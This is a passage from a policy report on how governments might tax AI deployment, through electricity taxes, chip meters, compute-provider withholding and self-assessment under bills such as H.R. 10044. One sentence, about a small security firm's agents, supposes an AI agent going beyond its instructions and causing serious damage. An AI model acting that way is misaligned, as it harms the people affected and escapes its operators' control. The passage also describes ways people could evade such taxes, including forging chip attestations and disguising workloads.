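Until the end of 2012, Germany charged people for public broadcasting according to the devices they owned. A household with a television paid €17.98 a month, and one with only a radio paid €5.76. From 2007, a computer with an internet connection also counted as a receiver because it could play broadcasts. Someone who owned a computer for work and had no radio or television could therefore owe the lower fee. Enforcement depended on people declaring their devices, and the broadcasters sent inspectors to visit those who had not.

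In January 2013 the German states replaced this with a flat charge of €17.98 a month for each home, whatever devices it contained, so inspectors no longer had reason to ask about televisions. The charge raised more than the broadcasters needed, so the states cut it to €17.50 in 2015. The Federal Constitutional Court largely upheld it in 2018, reasoning that people benefit from being able to receive the broadcasts whether or not they watch them.

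A levy on AI devices could easily develop in the same way. Once ordinary laptops and phones can all run a useful model, a tax on capable devices would cover nearly every household, and a household charge would raise the same money more simply. Such a charge could fund retraining or public services, but it would not discourage harmful use, because someone who ran agents all night would pay the same as a neighbour with no computer. The German court reasoned that a household may benefit from being able to watch programmes even if it never watches them. That reasoning doesn't extend to harm, because a household does no harm merely by being able to run a model.

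### Taxing electricity

Electricity is a more promising proxy in one respect, because a busy chip uses more of it than an idle one. An electricity tax therefore adds to the cost of each additional token. Utilities already meter power and send bills, so a system for collecting the tax exists.

Virginia began taxing the electricity that data centers use in July 2026. Wingfield (2026), in *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*, calls the tax the first of its kind. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), operators pay 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) until mid-2028. The utility adds the tax to the bill as a separate line, and operators that generate their own power report their use every quarter. The state keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds any excess in proportion to what each operator paid.

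Scott (2026) reports in *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly* that Virginia took in about $26 million for July and August, when it should have received about $100 million. Officials were still "optimistic" about reaching $600 million for the year, according to Kutner (2026) in *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million*. They may be right, because October brought in $66.5 million, according to Schmidt (2026) in *Virginia runs $394 million ahead of revenue forecast through October*, and eight more months at that level would take the total slightly above the cap. Virginia also kept its sales tax exemption for data center equipment, so it taxes the power that chips use but not qualifying purchases of the chips.

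Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a similar federal tax, H.R. 10102. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (2026) would charge 1 cent per kWh at any facility that mainly contains equipment for processing, storing or transmitting digital information, with a capacity or peak load above 1 megawatt (MW). The revenue would go in equal parts to conservation, housing, hazardous waste cleanup, highways and energy technology. Salinas presents the bill as a way for communities to share in the benefits of data centers, according to Capitol Releases, and it is not designed to price AI risk. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that she expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion kWh of taxed electricity. The House referred the bill to three committees on August 13, according to FastDemocracy's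 *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (2026).

To compare this with a token tax, suppose each chip draws 2 kW, including its share of the server and cooling. At 1 cent per kWh, the tax would be 2 cents an hour. A chip running Kimi K3 at 2,000 tokens a second processes 7.2 million tokens in that hour, so the tax is about 0.28 cents per million tokens. It would be 0.07 cents for DeepSeek-R1 at the benchmark speed and about 2 cents for Llama 3.1 405B. Matching a token tax of 50 cents per million tokens on Kimi K3 would take an electricity tax of $1.80 per kWh, roughly ten times what American households pay for electricity. That rate would also apply to data center work unrelated to AI, such as storing a bank's account records.

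The threshold exempts very large private clusters. At 2 kW each, 500 chips fit within 1 MW. Running Kimi K3 at full load, they could process 86 billion tokens a day. Their owner would owe nearly $16 million a year under a 50-cent token tax but nothing under the Salinas bill. Adding a few more chips would make the whole facility taxable, but the tax would still be only about $88,000 a year.

The owner could also split the chips between two buildings, because the bill doesn't combine the power use of separate sites. A cluster in a hospital basement might escape the tax at any size, depending on whether "facility" means the server room or the hospital. Lowering the threshold to reach the home server with two graphics cards would achieve little. That server uses roughly 60 kWh a month for AI, so the tax would be 60 cents, compared with about $3,400 under a 50-cent token tax.

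Other proposals try to separate AI from ordinary computing. Senator Mark Warner's bill would take a tax break away from data centers that devote at least 20% of their use to AI. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson (2026), in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, point out that the bill doesn't specify how to measure the 20%. For their revenue estimates, they assume that between 35% and 70% of data centers would meet the test. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed a tax on data center operators' gross receipts that would exempt small data centers and corporate IT departments. Most private clusters belong to corporate IT departments, so his tax would leave out much of the use that a token tax misses.

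### Counting use on the chip

A chip could remove the need to guess at its use by counting arithmetic operations, hours of activity or energy. It can't count tokens, which exist only in software, so a tax based on its counter would be a tax on computing. Irwin and colleagues concede that such a tax may be easier to audit than a token tax, but they consider it a less stable measure of the economic value that AI displaces. In their example, a developer halves the operations needed to write 1,000 tokens of website code, which halves the tax even though the code is worth as much as before.

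NVIDIA's management software already reports how busy each data center GPU is and how much energy it has used. These readings help a company run its own cluster, but the software makes a poor tax meter because the owner controls it and the energy count resets whenever the driver reloads.

Trusted hardware could make the readings harder to fake. NVIDIA's data center chips since the H100 can sign a statement about themselves with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, a process called attestation. This lets a customer check that a rented chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, the low-level software that controls it. For a tax, the firmware would also have to keep a running total of the chip's work and include it in the signed statement. Irwin and colleagues list this kind of check as a research question, along with on-chip tracking.

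Attestation mainly protects against people who don't have physical access to the machine, but a self-hoster has that access and would save money by tampering. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted attestation keys from servers with Intel and AMD processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. With the keys, they could forge attestations, including ones for NVIDIA's protected GPUs. A company with thousands of chips might not want its engineers opening servers to cheat on tax, but a small operator could save a lot of money with an afternoon's work.

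Licences would give the government more leverage, because a chip without a valid one would stop working. Chipmakers have sold hardware on similar terms. Some of Intel's server processors from 2023 had features that stayed off until the customer bought a licence. In 2024 the researcher James Petrie published a design for "offline licensing" of AI chips, in which each chip needs a current licence from a regulator to keep running. If this were used for a tax, each licence could cover a fixed amount of computing, and the owner would buy more when it ran out. Owners would therefore pay for additional use, which they don't under a one-time tax at the shop. Petrie designed the system to prevent dangerous training runs, and it remains a proposal.

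Neither counters nor licences solve the problem that the hardware has other uses, and NVIDIA's experience shows how hard it is to restrict even one use. In 2021 it sold a gaming card, the RTX 3060, that was meant to detect Ethereum mining and run it at half speed. Within weeks NVIDIA accidentally released a driver that removed the limit, and by May 2022 mining software could bypass it completely. A meter that charged only for inference would be easier to evade than the mining limit, because Ethereum mining is one fixed calculation, while language models share most of their arithmetic with image generators and scientific software, and their owners can rewrite the code.

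### Registers, older chips and smuggling

A tax at sale misses every chip that people already own. If a legislature debated the tax for a year, companies would also buy early, and each chip delivered before the tax began would save its owner tens of thousands of dollars. Owners would also keep older chips for longer. An H200 that draws 1.5 kW, including cooling, uses about 7.5 cents of electricity per million DeepSeek-R1 tokens at 10 cents per kWh. Its owner might normally replace it with a faster chip, but not if the replacement carried a tax of 50 cents per million tokens.

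An annual charge on every chip, like a vehicle tax, would cover chips already sold, but it would need a register of who owns each one. Irwin and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Girish Sastry and others for an international register of advanced GPUs and call for feasibility studies. The register would have to follow chips through resale, bankruptcy and scrapping, which is manageable for servers that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars but much harder for gaming cards that people sell to each other online. Petrie's design could also cover some older hardware, since it works through a firmware update and the H100 appears to have the necessary security features. But owners of untaxed chips would have an incentive not to install the update.

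A tax as large as $254,000 a chip would also make smuggling profitable, since GPUs are small enough to carry in a suitcase. Chip smuggling has already proved hard to stop under export controls. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Companies that have audited accounts and need the manufacturer's support would mostly pay the tax, but they could avoid it legally by keeping their chips in another country and using them over the internet. Albrecht suggests Canada and the Gulf states as likely destinations.

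Location checks might help find smuggled chips. NVIDIA announced optional software in December 2025 that can estimate where a chip is, and the Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, called for location checks on exported chips. Neither would let a tax office measure how much anyone used a chip.

These methods differ greatly in what they reveal about people. A tax at the shop requires no information about use, which is its main advantage. A register reveals who owns powerful hardware, which both tax inspectors and thieves could use. A counter that reported one number a year would reveal little more than an electricity meter does. Taxing only AI would seriously reduce privacy, because someone would have to check whether a home computer spent the night running a language model or rendering a film.

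## Collecting the tax through companies that rent out computing

Compute providers own the machines they rent out and bill for them by the hour, so a government could have them add a tax to each bill. The government would not need a register of chips or a counter on each one. Unlike a one-time tax on the chip, the charge would continue for as long as the customer rented the machine. But providers sell machine time, and a deployment tax depends on what the customer uses it for.

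### What the provider knows about a renter

Suppose a publisher rents a server with eight H100 chips for a weekend, installs an open-weight model and translates its back catalogue. Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, looked at what a compute provider could learn about such a customer. They wanted cloud companies to help regulate advanced AI and drew on interviews with six providers and on published privacy policies. The table summarises their findings.

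| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Chip type, number of chips, hours | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at some cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably at some cost in speed |
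| The customer's software and data, including the model, prompts and answers | No, by design | Not applicable |

The provider knows that the publisher used eight H100s for 48 hours, or 384 chip-hours. At $6.98 per chip-hour, the price Patil paid for the tests described earlier, the bill is about $2,680.

The provider could calculate an upper limit on the tokens from the chip type and the hours. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting, and its simplest version multiplies the chips' top speed by the hours. An H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision, and a model needs roughly two operations per active parameter to process a token, so the limit for an 8-billion-parameter model is about 125,000 tokens a second. In Patil's tests, a chip running a model of that size processed about 19,000 tokens a second at full load, counting input and output, and 765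 at one request a second. The limit is more than six times the rate at full load and more than 160 times the rate at one request a second. It would also be much lower for a larger model, and the provider doesn't know which model the publisher chose.

### The three-stage audit

Irwin and colleagues want compute providers to check the token counts that AI companies report to the government. In their scheme, an AI company rents machines, sells tokens to the public and owes tax on those tokens. The company can underreport its tokens because only it sees how its model produces an answer. It could count the same text as fewer tokens, since there is often more than one valid way to split text into tokens. It could also leave out reasoning tokens, which a model generates while working on a problem and which the customer may never see.

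The audit starts with the compute provider comparing the company's reported token count with its own logs, without looking inside the model. The provider would have to collect token-level data, which compute providers don't normally do. Irwin and colleagues suggest research into watermarks, hidden patterns in generated text that might help confirm the number of tokens and the type of model. They also suggest trying to estimate the hidden reasoning from the question and answer alone.

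If the outside check fails, the auditor would identify the type of model and charge a standard rate based on the average number of tokens such a model uses in a run. An independent commission would update the rates. The idea comes from Norway, which taxes oil companies on official "norm prices" instead of the prices they report. Those official prices can be close to the true ones because similar oil sells for similar prices on a world market. But AI requests have no comparable typical size, since one user may ask for a synonym and another for a summary of a 600-page report.

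If the standard rate also fails, the company has to show outside auditors how its system generates text. Irwin and colleagues would keep this inspection as a last resort because companies treat the details as trade secrets. But they say outside checks and standard rates are unsolved problems, so for now every audit would have to go straight to the inspection.

Many compute providers are also AI providers. Irwin and colleagues would put the same duties on a combined company, so Google, for example, would check its own token counts. An outside auditor would also have to check the token logs.

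The publisher in the example sells no tokens and reports no count, so auditors have nothing to check. Irwin and colleagues say that self-hosted models lack the natural intermediary that makes their scheme work. That is true of a private cluster, but the publisher rents from a compute provider. If the law made renters report their tokens, the provider could at least check whether eight H100s could have processed that many in a weekend. Inspection might even be easier than at an AI company, because an open-weight model is not a trade secret. The prompts could still be very sensitive, especially if the renter were a hospital.

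### Withholding a standard charge per chip-hour

A simpler design works like the income tax that employers withhold from wages. The compute provider adds a standard charge to every chip-hour and sends the money to the government. A deployment tax covers only inference, so customers who can prove they used the chips for something else, such as training a model, get a refund.

Suppose the government wants to match a token tax of 50 cents per million tokens and presumes that an H100 processes 4 million tokens an hour. The charge is then $2 per chip-hour, so the provider collects $768 in tax on the publisher's weekend rental, on top of the $2,680 rent. The table shows what the publisher would have owed under the token tax, using the speeds from Patil's tests.

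| Use of the eight chips | Tokens processed | Token tax | Result of withholding $768 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weather simulation | None | $0 | Refund of $768 |
| Translation at one request a second per chip | 1.06 billion | $529 | Refund of $239 |
| Translation at full load | 25.9 billion | $13,000 | No refund; $12,200 untaxed |

At full load the publisher pays about 3 cents per million tokens and has no reason to tell anyone. As with a tax on chip sales, the government could presume full use and let everyone else claim refunds. It would then withhold $13,000 on a rent of $2,680. A chemist who rented the same server would have to pay that tax, almost five times the rent, and wait for a refund.

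Even with better data, no single rate could correctly convert chip time into tokens. Aun, Liew and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Token-as-a-Utility* for servers that handle several requests at once. Suppose a model reads 16 GB of weights to generate a token, plus 0.5 GB of stored context for each conversation. If one customer runs 32 conversations together, the machine reads the weights once and the context 32 times, a total of 32 GB for 32 tokens. If another customer runs them one after another, the machine reads 16.5 GB each time, or 528 GB for the same number of tokens. The second customer needs about sixteen times as much machine time, so any fixed rate is wrong for at least one of them.

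Aun and colleagues ran their simulations to find a fair way to bill customers, not to design a tax, but the results show how much information a good tax rate would need. Charging by plain token count mispriced customers by a factor of 7.36. Weighting the tokens by the work each model needs to do reduced this to 2.39, and a later adjustment for how many requests had shared the machine reduced it to 1.06. That adjustment depends on records from inside the software that serves the model, and on a rented server that software belongs to the customer.

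An hourly charge also affects behaviour differently from a token tax. The publisher can reduce it without translating fewer pages, by sending more requests at once and returning the server on Saturday night. Extra tokens within a paid hour are untaxed.

Withholding fits a percentage tax much better. If AI providers owe 10% of what they charge for tokens, compute providers can withhold 10% of the rent, which is $268 for the weekend, without having to estimate how many tokens the publisher used. Customers who buy tokens and those who rent machines would then face roughly the same percentage tax, so the tax would give them little reason to switch. Renters would pay for idle hours, but token buyers also pay for a provider's idle hours through the price.

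AI providers that rent their machines would pay twice under either version. American sales taxes have long dealt with a similar problem through resale certificates, which let a shop buy its stock untaxed because it will collect tax from its own customers. An AI provider registered for the token tax could give its compute provider a similar certificate.

Nearly all customers who rent servers with eight H100s are businesses. Under a tax that exempts business use, the government would therefore collect money from the publisher and then refund nearly all of it. Withholding makes more sense for a tax without that exemption.

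### Checking what the customer did

Refunds give every renter a reason to claim that it used its chips for something other than inference. Heim and colleagues describe a process for regulating large training runs that would also suit refund claims. The customer declares what it will use the machines for, the provider automatically checks the declaration against usage data, which is called workload classification, and staff investigate the doubtful cases. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance (2024)* listed how to classify workloads reliably while protecting customers' privacy as an open question.

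In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They ran 162 different jobs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and their software distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It was less accurate when they disguised the training as other work. The readings don't reveal the model or the data, so a provider could collect them without reading anyone's prompts.

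But Rahman and Tajdari wanted to catch secret training, so their main test puts chatbots in the same category as film rendering. A tax office needs to separate chatbots from both rendering and training.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) comes closer, reporting 97% accuracy in sorting work on an H200 chip into training, inference and non-AI computing. The researchers measured the current in the chip's power supply 10 million times a second while it ran 17 open-weight language models and 25 other programs, and they tested the method on models it had not been trained on. The method doesn't need the operator's cooperation, but a provider would have to fit probes to its servers because ordinary power monitoring takes readings far less often.

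Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each false alarm meant reporting a customer to a regulator. A tax can tolerate more mistakes. If a weather forecaster rents 10,000 chip-hours and the check wrongly labels 3% of them as inference, the forecaster loses $600 of a $20,000 refund. But the errors probably won't be spread evenly. A program that resembles inference could fail the check nearly every time, so its owner would need a way to appeal.

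Disguise is a bigger worry, and the published tests don't cover the kind that matters for tax. Both teams tried to disguise training as something else, because they had in mind a developer hiding a forbidden training run. A tax evader would want to disguise inference as training or scientific computing. Rahman and Tajdari note that training uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, so imitating it would presumably waste a lot of rented time. Whether that waste would cost more than the tax depends on the tax rate. Simple rules of thumb don't help much. For example, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers it too unreliable to assume that training uses more precise numbers than inference, since developers have trained large models at low precision.

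Another approach is to test the customer's declaration. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares general classifiers with a detector based on separate recordings of known workloads on the same chip. To verify a refund claim, a provider could record the forecaster's program running once and later check that the rented chips behaved the same way.

Classification could confirm that the publisher was running a language model all weekend, but it still wouldn't show the number of tokens, so it couldn't establish whether the publisher owed $529 or $13,000.

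### When the provider can't look inside

Customers with sensitive data can rent machines that support confidential computing, in which the processor and the AI chip keep the customer's software and data in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read. The provider therefore can't inspect the software. Confidential computing doesn't hide the chip type, the hours or the power supply, so it doesn't affect a standard charge, and measurements like those on the H200 may still work.

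Confidential computing could also make it easier for renters to prove that their token counts are honest, using the attestation described earlier. A renter could run an approved inference engine that counts tokens and signs the total, without revealing any prompts to the tax office. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully validated such methods in commercial use.

Rented machines are a better place to try this than private clusters, because a renter would need help from someone in the data center to forge the signature. The signed count would still miss tokens the renter processed with other software, so the provider would have to compare that count with how busy the chips had been.

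### Who the customer is

To tax rented computing, the United States would also need to establish which customers are in the country. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule under two executive orders that would require American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers, but not their American ones (the rule is reproduced in Justia, 2024). According to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence*, the companies would also have to make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same.

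The rule never took effect. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). In spring 2026, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* (2024) still showed the department processing the comments it had received by April 2024. President Trump rescinded one of the two executive orders in January 2025.

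Even a final version would have helped little with a domestic tax, because it would not have covered an American publisher renting an American server. Tax law has its own ways to locate customers. Under EU VAT rules for digital services, the seller generally needs two pieces of evidence that agree on the customer's location, such as a billing address and an internet address. A determined customer can fake both, but a company that wants to deduct the rent as a business expense has a good reason to give its real name.

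The industry's objections to the proposal show how customers could respond to a tax. Amazon's cloud business warned that the rule could drive customers to foreign providers and to "less secure on-premises infrastructure", according to Sara Friedman's *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal* (2024). Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* reports that other companies also warned about foreign clouds. Amazon had an interest in avoiding the paperwork, but its warning is more plausible for a tax, because an identity check takes an honest customer a few minutes, while a $2 charge per chip-hour would add 29% to the rent of an H100.

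The government has since imposed stricter checks for a narrower purpose. On November 19, 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, brought in a rule on remote access to AI chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centers abroad to investigate who owns their customers, including indirect owners. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data center if they know it will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo.

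Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed used in export law. An H100 counts for about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, which would rent for about $46 million a year at Patil's price. The rule counts linked data centers together, so a provider can't stay under the threshold by spreading one customer's work across its sites. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the ones that choose social media posts. Data centers that rely on this exemption will have to show what their customers' chips are doing, as renters would to get a tax refund.

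### What online marketplaces can teach

American states already make a few large intermediaries collect a tax that many small sellers would otherwise have to collect. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *South Dakota v. Wayfair* that states could make sellers collect sales tax even if they had no shop or warehouse in the state. It was still hard to collect from the huge number of small businesses that sell through sites such as Amazon and eBay. Every state with a general sales tax now requires the marketplace to collect it. When someone in Ohio buys a lamp from a small seller in Oregon, the site works out the Ohio tax, adds it to the price and sends it to Ohio. The EU introduced similar rules in 2021 for many goods from sellers outside it.

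An online marketplace can collect sales tax on a lamp because it knows the item, price and delivery address, and handles the payment. Compute providers have equivalent information about rentals, so they could collect a percentage of the rent in the same way. They can't collect a tax on tokens this way, because a publisher that rents computing doesn't buy tokens through them.

Marketplace rules would be most useful for people who rent out gaming PCs. A site such as Vast.ai already takes the renter's payment and passes on the owner's share, so it could withhold 10% for thousands of owners who will never file a return for this tax. A standard charge would be much harder to set because a card's output depends on how it is used. An RTX 5090 serving one person at 75 tokens a second produces 270,000 tokens an hour, for a tax of 13.5 cents. The two-card home server described earlier produces about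 4 million an hour when it handles eight requests at once, for a tax of about $1 per card. Owners and renters who know each other could also arrange payment privately, although they would lose the site's protection against fraud.

Small cloud companies could collect the tax with the same billing software they use for sales tax. If they were exempt, as small out-of-state sellers are in many states, customers could avoid the tax by dividing their work among several exempt clouds. Heim and colleagues compare this with "structuring", in which people split a bank deposit to stay below the reporting limit. Charging the tax from the first chip-hour removes the incentive, because eight hours at one provider are taxed the same as one hour at each of eight.

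### Clouds abroad

The publisher could just as easily rent a server in Canada or the Gulf. A tax based on the customer's location would cover the rental in principle, but as with foreign AI providers, it would be hard to collect from a server company that does no business in the United States.

The BIS rule uses foreign data centers' need for American chips to impose requirements on them. A government could try to make tax collection another condition of supplying the chips, but American law makes this difficult. Congress allows export controls for national security and foreign policy, and it has barred fees for export licence applications. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports. A treaty under which countries collected the tax for each other would suit this purpose better, but the countries that hope to attract the data centers would have to agree to it.

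### Servers in someone else's building

Many companies own their servers but keep them in a commercial data center, an arrangement called colocation. The landlord supplies space, cooling, electricity and a network connection, but doesn't rent out any computing. It knows the tenant's name and how much power and data the tenant uses, but it may not know which chips are in the rack. The landlord can't collect a charge per chip-hour unless the tenant declares its chips.

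The landlord's meters also reveal much less than a probe on a single chip, since they usually measure a whole rack or room. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models what an outsider could detect from an entire data center's electricity use. Its method looks for the regular rhythm of one large training run against a background of smaller jobs. A tenant's use of an open-weight model to answer employees' questions would be part of the background that the method tries to filter out.

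A tax on rented machines would therefore encourage heavy users to buy their own. Suppose the standard tax charge for a B300 is $1.80 an hour, based on Kimi K3 running at half load. A customer renting eight of them continuously for five years would pay $631,000 in tax. Owning such a server for the same period would cost $1.013 million in full, including power and maintenance, according to the estimate cited earlier. A customer who needed a server all year would therefore have a strong reason to buy one. The publisher that needed one only for a weekend of translation would keep renting and pay the tax.

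The law would also have to define what counts as renting out computing. The proposed identification rule seems to have been broad, since Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) mention managed data centers in which the provider hosts computers dedicated to a single client. But a provider could sell one of those computers to the client, leave it in the same rack and keep charging for power, space and repairs. The client would then run the same model on the same chips without renting any computing.

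## Requiring self-hosting companies to declare and pay

A company that runs a model on its own servers has no AI provider or compute provider to collect a tax from it, but the government can still require the company to pay the tax itself. Companies already pay income tax through self-assessment, in which they work out their own tax, file a return and pay, and officials later check some of the returns. For a token tax, the company would have to disclose that it runs a model, count or estimate its tokens, and put a value on them if the tax is a percentage.

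### What H.R. 10044 would charge

The main proposal to tax self-hosters directly is H.R. 10044, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Representative Greg Casar and two other House Democrats introduced in August. It would tax foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents, and spend the money on public jobs. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a statement from Casar's office, a company that deploys an open-weight model owes the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. A bank that ran Kimi K3 in its own data center to do its clerks' work would therefore owe the tax, even though it bought no tokens.

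The calculation appears in PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a service that tracks bills. A taxpayer owes the larger of two amounts:

> token amount = fair market value of tokens processed × token rate

> transaction amount = payments for AI services, including certain dealings between related companies × transaction rate

The token rate starts at 2% and the transaction rate at 3%. Both rise once U-4 unemployment, which includes people who have given up looking for work, exceeds 5%. The bill excludes some research and non-profit uses, and the Treasury would write the detailed rules with the Commerce and Labor departments.

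PRIA describes the taxpayers as those who develop, sell access to or modify a qualifying model. A company that retrained Kimi K3 on its own insurance policies might count as modifying it, regardless of how it used the result. A company that ran the downloaded weights without modifying them would owe tax only under the workforce rule.

In an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, Casar says the bill uses the higher of two amounts so that companies can't escape the tax by redefining a token. Leddy reports that the bill defines tokens as discrete units of data, which leaves some room for redefinition. But the safeguard doesn't work for self-hosting, because with no sales the transaction amount is normally zero and the whole tax depends on the company's own count and valuation.

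Self-hosters also get a lower rate. A company that processes tokens on its own server pays 2% of their market value. An AI provider pays the greater of that amount and 3% of its sale price, so it pays 3% when it sells the same tokens at market value.

### Valuing tokens that nobody sells

Suppose an insurance company runs Kimi K3 on a server with eight B300 chips and processes 200 billion tokens a year, about 40% of what the server can handle. The tokens have no price, so someone has to choose one. The table applies the 2% rate to three possible values for the tokens, using figures from earlier in the report.

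| Basis for the valuation | Value per million tokens | Value of a year's tokens | Tax at 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average price paid by people on OpenRouter | $0.41 | $82,000 | $1,640 |
| Full cost of the server | $1.01 | $203,000 | $4,050 |
| List price of Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $7.00 | $1,400,000 | $28,000 |

The price of hosted tokens from the same open-weight model would best match the ordinary meaning of fair market value, and the OpenRouter average roughly approximates it. The Claude price might be what the insurer paid before it switched. The server's cost is the easiest figure to find in the accounts, but it hardly changes with use, so a tax based on it would be a tax on owning the server.

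If the model replaced ten claims handlers who cost $80,000 each, the insurer would save $800,000 a year in pay, and even the highest tax bill, $28,000, would be only 3.5% of that. The insurer would have little reason to cheat at the starting rate. The tax office would also have little reason to check, because a week's audit could easily cost more than $1,640.

Both would change if unemployment rose. At an illustrative token rate of 20%, the insurer would owe between $16,400 and $280,000. Companies would gain most from hiding their use when the government most needed money for the jobs program.

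A physical unit would avoid the valuation problem. Tax columnist Leahey (2026) notes that a bill from Senator Mark Kelly defines a unit of "computational processing" as 10 kilobytes of binary data. That is about 2,500 tokens of English text. If the same unit applied to images, a one-megabyte picture would count as much as 250,000 tokens of text, so the unit is simple but a poor guide to value or harm. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026), Kelly's taxes are aimed at the largest technology companies, so the insurer would probably owe nothing.

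### What counts as reducing workforce costs

The workforce rule follows from the bill's purpose, which Casar's office presents as offsetting the tax break a company gets when it automates a job. About three quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labor, according to Ramzanali. Bill Gates similarly says that the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines", as Fortune (2026) reports.

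The rule is easy to apply if the insurer dismisses ten claims handlers and tells investors that a model now does their work. It is much harder to apply if the insurer stops replacing people who leave, or doubles its business without hiring. A start-up that has used models from its first day has no earlier payroll to compare against. In each case, officials would have to estimate how many people the company would have employed without the model, and the company would know far more about that than the officials.

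Another bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would require employers to estimate what percentage of their layoffs was due to AI. A summary on Congress.wiki lists disputes among the likely drawbacks. Companies would have little to gain from a low estimate under that bill, because it would only be used for government statistics, but under H.R. 10044 a low estimate could remove the tax.

The rule would be a bad fit for a corrective tax. A security firm with four employees might run agents day and night to look for weaknesses in other companies' networks. Nobody did this work before, so the firm has cut no workforce costs, but an agent that goes beyond its instructions could do serious damage. The insurer's model reads claim forms and drafts letters, and the worst likely outcome is a wrong payment. Yet the insurer would owe the tax and the security firm might not. The government therefore couldn't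 turn the bill into a tax on risk just by raising the rate, though this isn't a flaw in a bill meant to pay for jobs.

### A company that hides its models

Irwin and colleagues present the self-hosting problem as a threat model, which in computer security describes an adversary and what it can do. Their adversary is the company discussed earlier, which avoids APIs and hides open-source models on its own machines.

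A self-hosting company differs from the dishonest AI provider in the main audit scheme because it can hide the fact that it uses AI at all. The provider can lie about how many tokens it sold, but it is known to exist, since its customers have invoices and a compute provider may hold records of its work. Irwin and colleagues therefore say that any method of checking token counts has to be paired with a way to find out which companies use AI labor.

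They suggest adapting the watermarks and other checks proposed for AI providers, but watermarks seem unlikely to help much. The software that generates the text has to insert the watermark, and the self-hoster chooses that software and can turn the watermark off. Much of the text also never leaves the company, so an auditor would need access inside the company to check it.

The revenue threshold would also need to change to cover self-hosters. A threshold based on AI revenue would exempt nearly all of them, because a company such as an insurer may have billions of dollars in revenue and none of it from AI. The threshold would have to depend on total revenue or on how much AI hardware the company owns.

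### What an auditor could check

Hiding a large server from the tax office is harder than assumed in the threat model, because the owner usually wants to deduct its cost. A company that spends $1 million on AI hardware lists it as an asset and claims depreciation on its income tax return. If it kept the server secret, it would give up a deduction worth up to $210,000 at the 21% federal corporate tax rate, far more than the insurer would save by evading the token tax.

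Once auditors know about the server, they can check whether the declared figure is plausible. Suppose the insurer declares 20 billion tokens instead of 200 billion. The server could process about 505 billion a year, so if the declaration were accurate, the server would have been busy only 4% of the time and the insurer would have paid about $10 per million tokens for something it could have bought for less than a dollar. Some companies do accept such costs for privacy, and others buy servers and barely use them, so the low figure justifies more questions but doesn't prove that the insurer underreported.

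Power bills can help answer those questions if the server has its own meter. A machine that drew close to its maximum power every working day was not idle 96% of the time. The auditor would still need to rule out training and other computing as the cause of the power use.

The best evidence of a company's AI use is in its software. Unlike the AI companies that Casar describes in The American Prospect, a self-hosting company doesn't need token counts to bill customers, but it often has other reasons to count tokens. The vLLM engine keeps running totals of the tokens it reads and writes, and many companies store these totals to monitor performance. If the IT department divides the server's cost among other departments, an auditor can compare the tax return with those internal charges. A dishonest company would then have to falsify both the return and the charges and keep them consistent.

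A law could require companies to keep these logs, but an engineer could still delete or edit them. At a large company, many employees would know about the fraud, and any of them could report it. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) pays informants 15% to 30% of what it collects in large cases, which generally must involve more than $2 million. At a token tax rate of 2%, a company would have to hide about $100 million worth of tokens to owe that much, before penalties and interest, so informants would matter more if the rate were higher.

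Taxpayers report income more accurately when someone else also reports it to the government. The IRS estimates that from 2014 to 2016, they misreported about 1% of wages, which employers report and withhold tax from, but 55% of income that nobody else reported. Self-hosted tokens are closer to the second kind of income because no outsider reports a token count to the government, though audited accounts and internal logs would help it check what companies declare.

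### Use tax on purchases from other states

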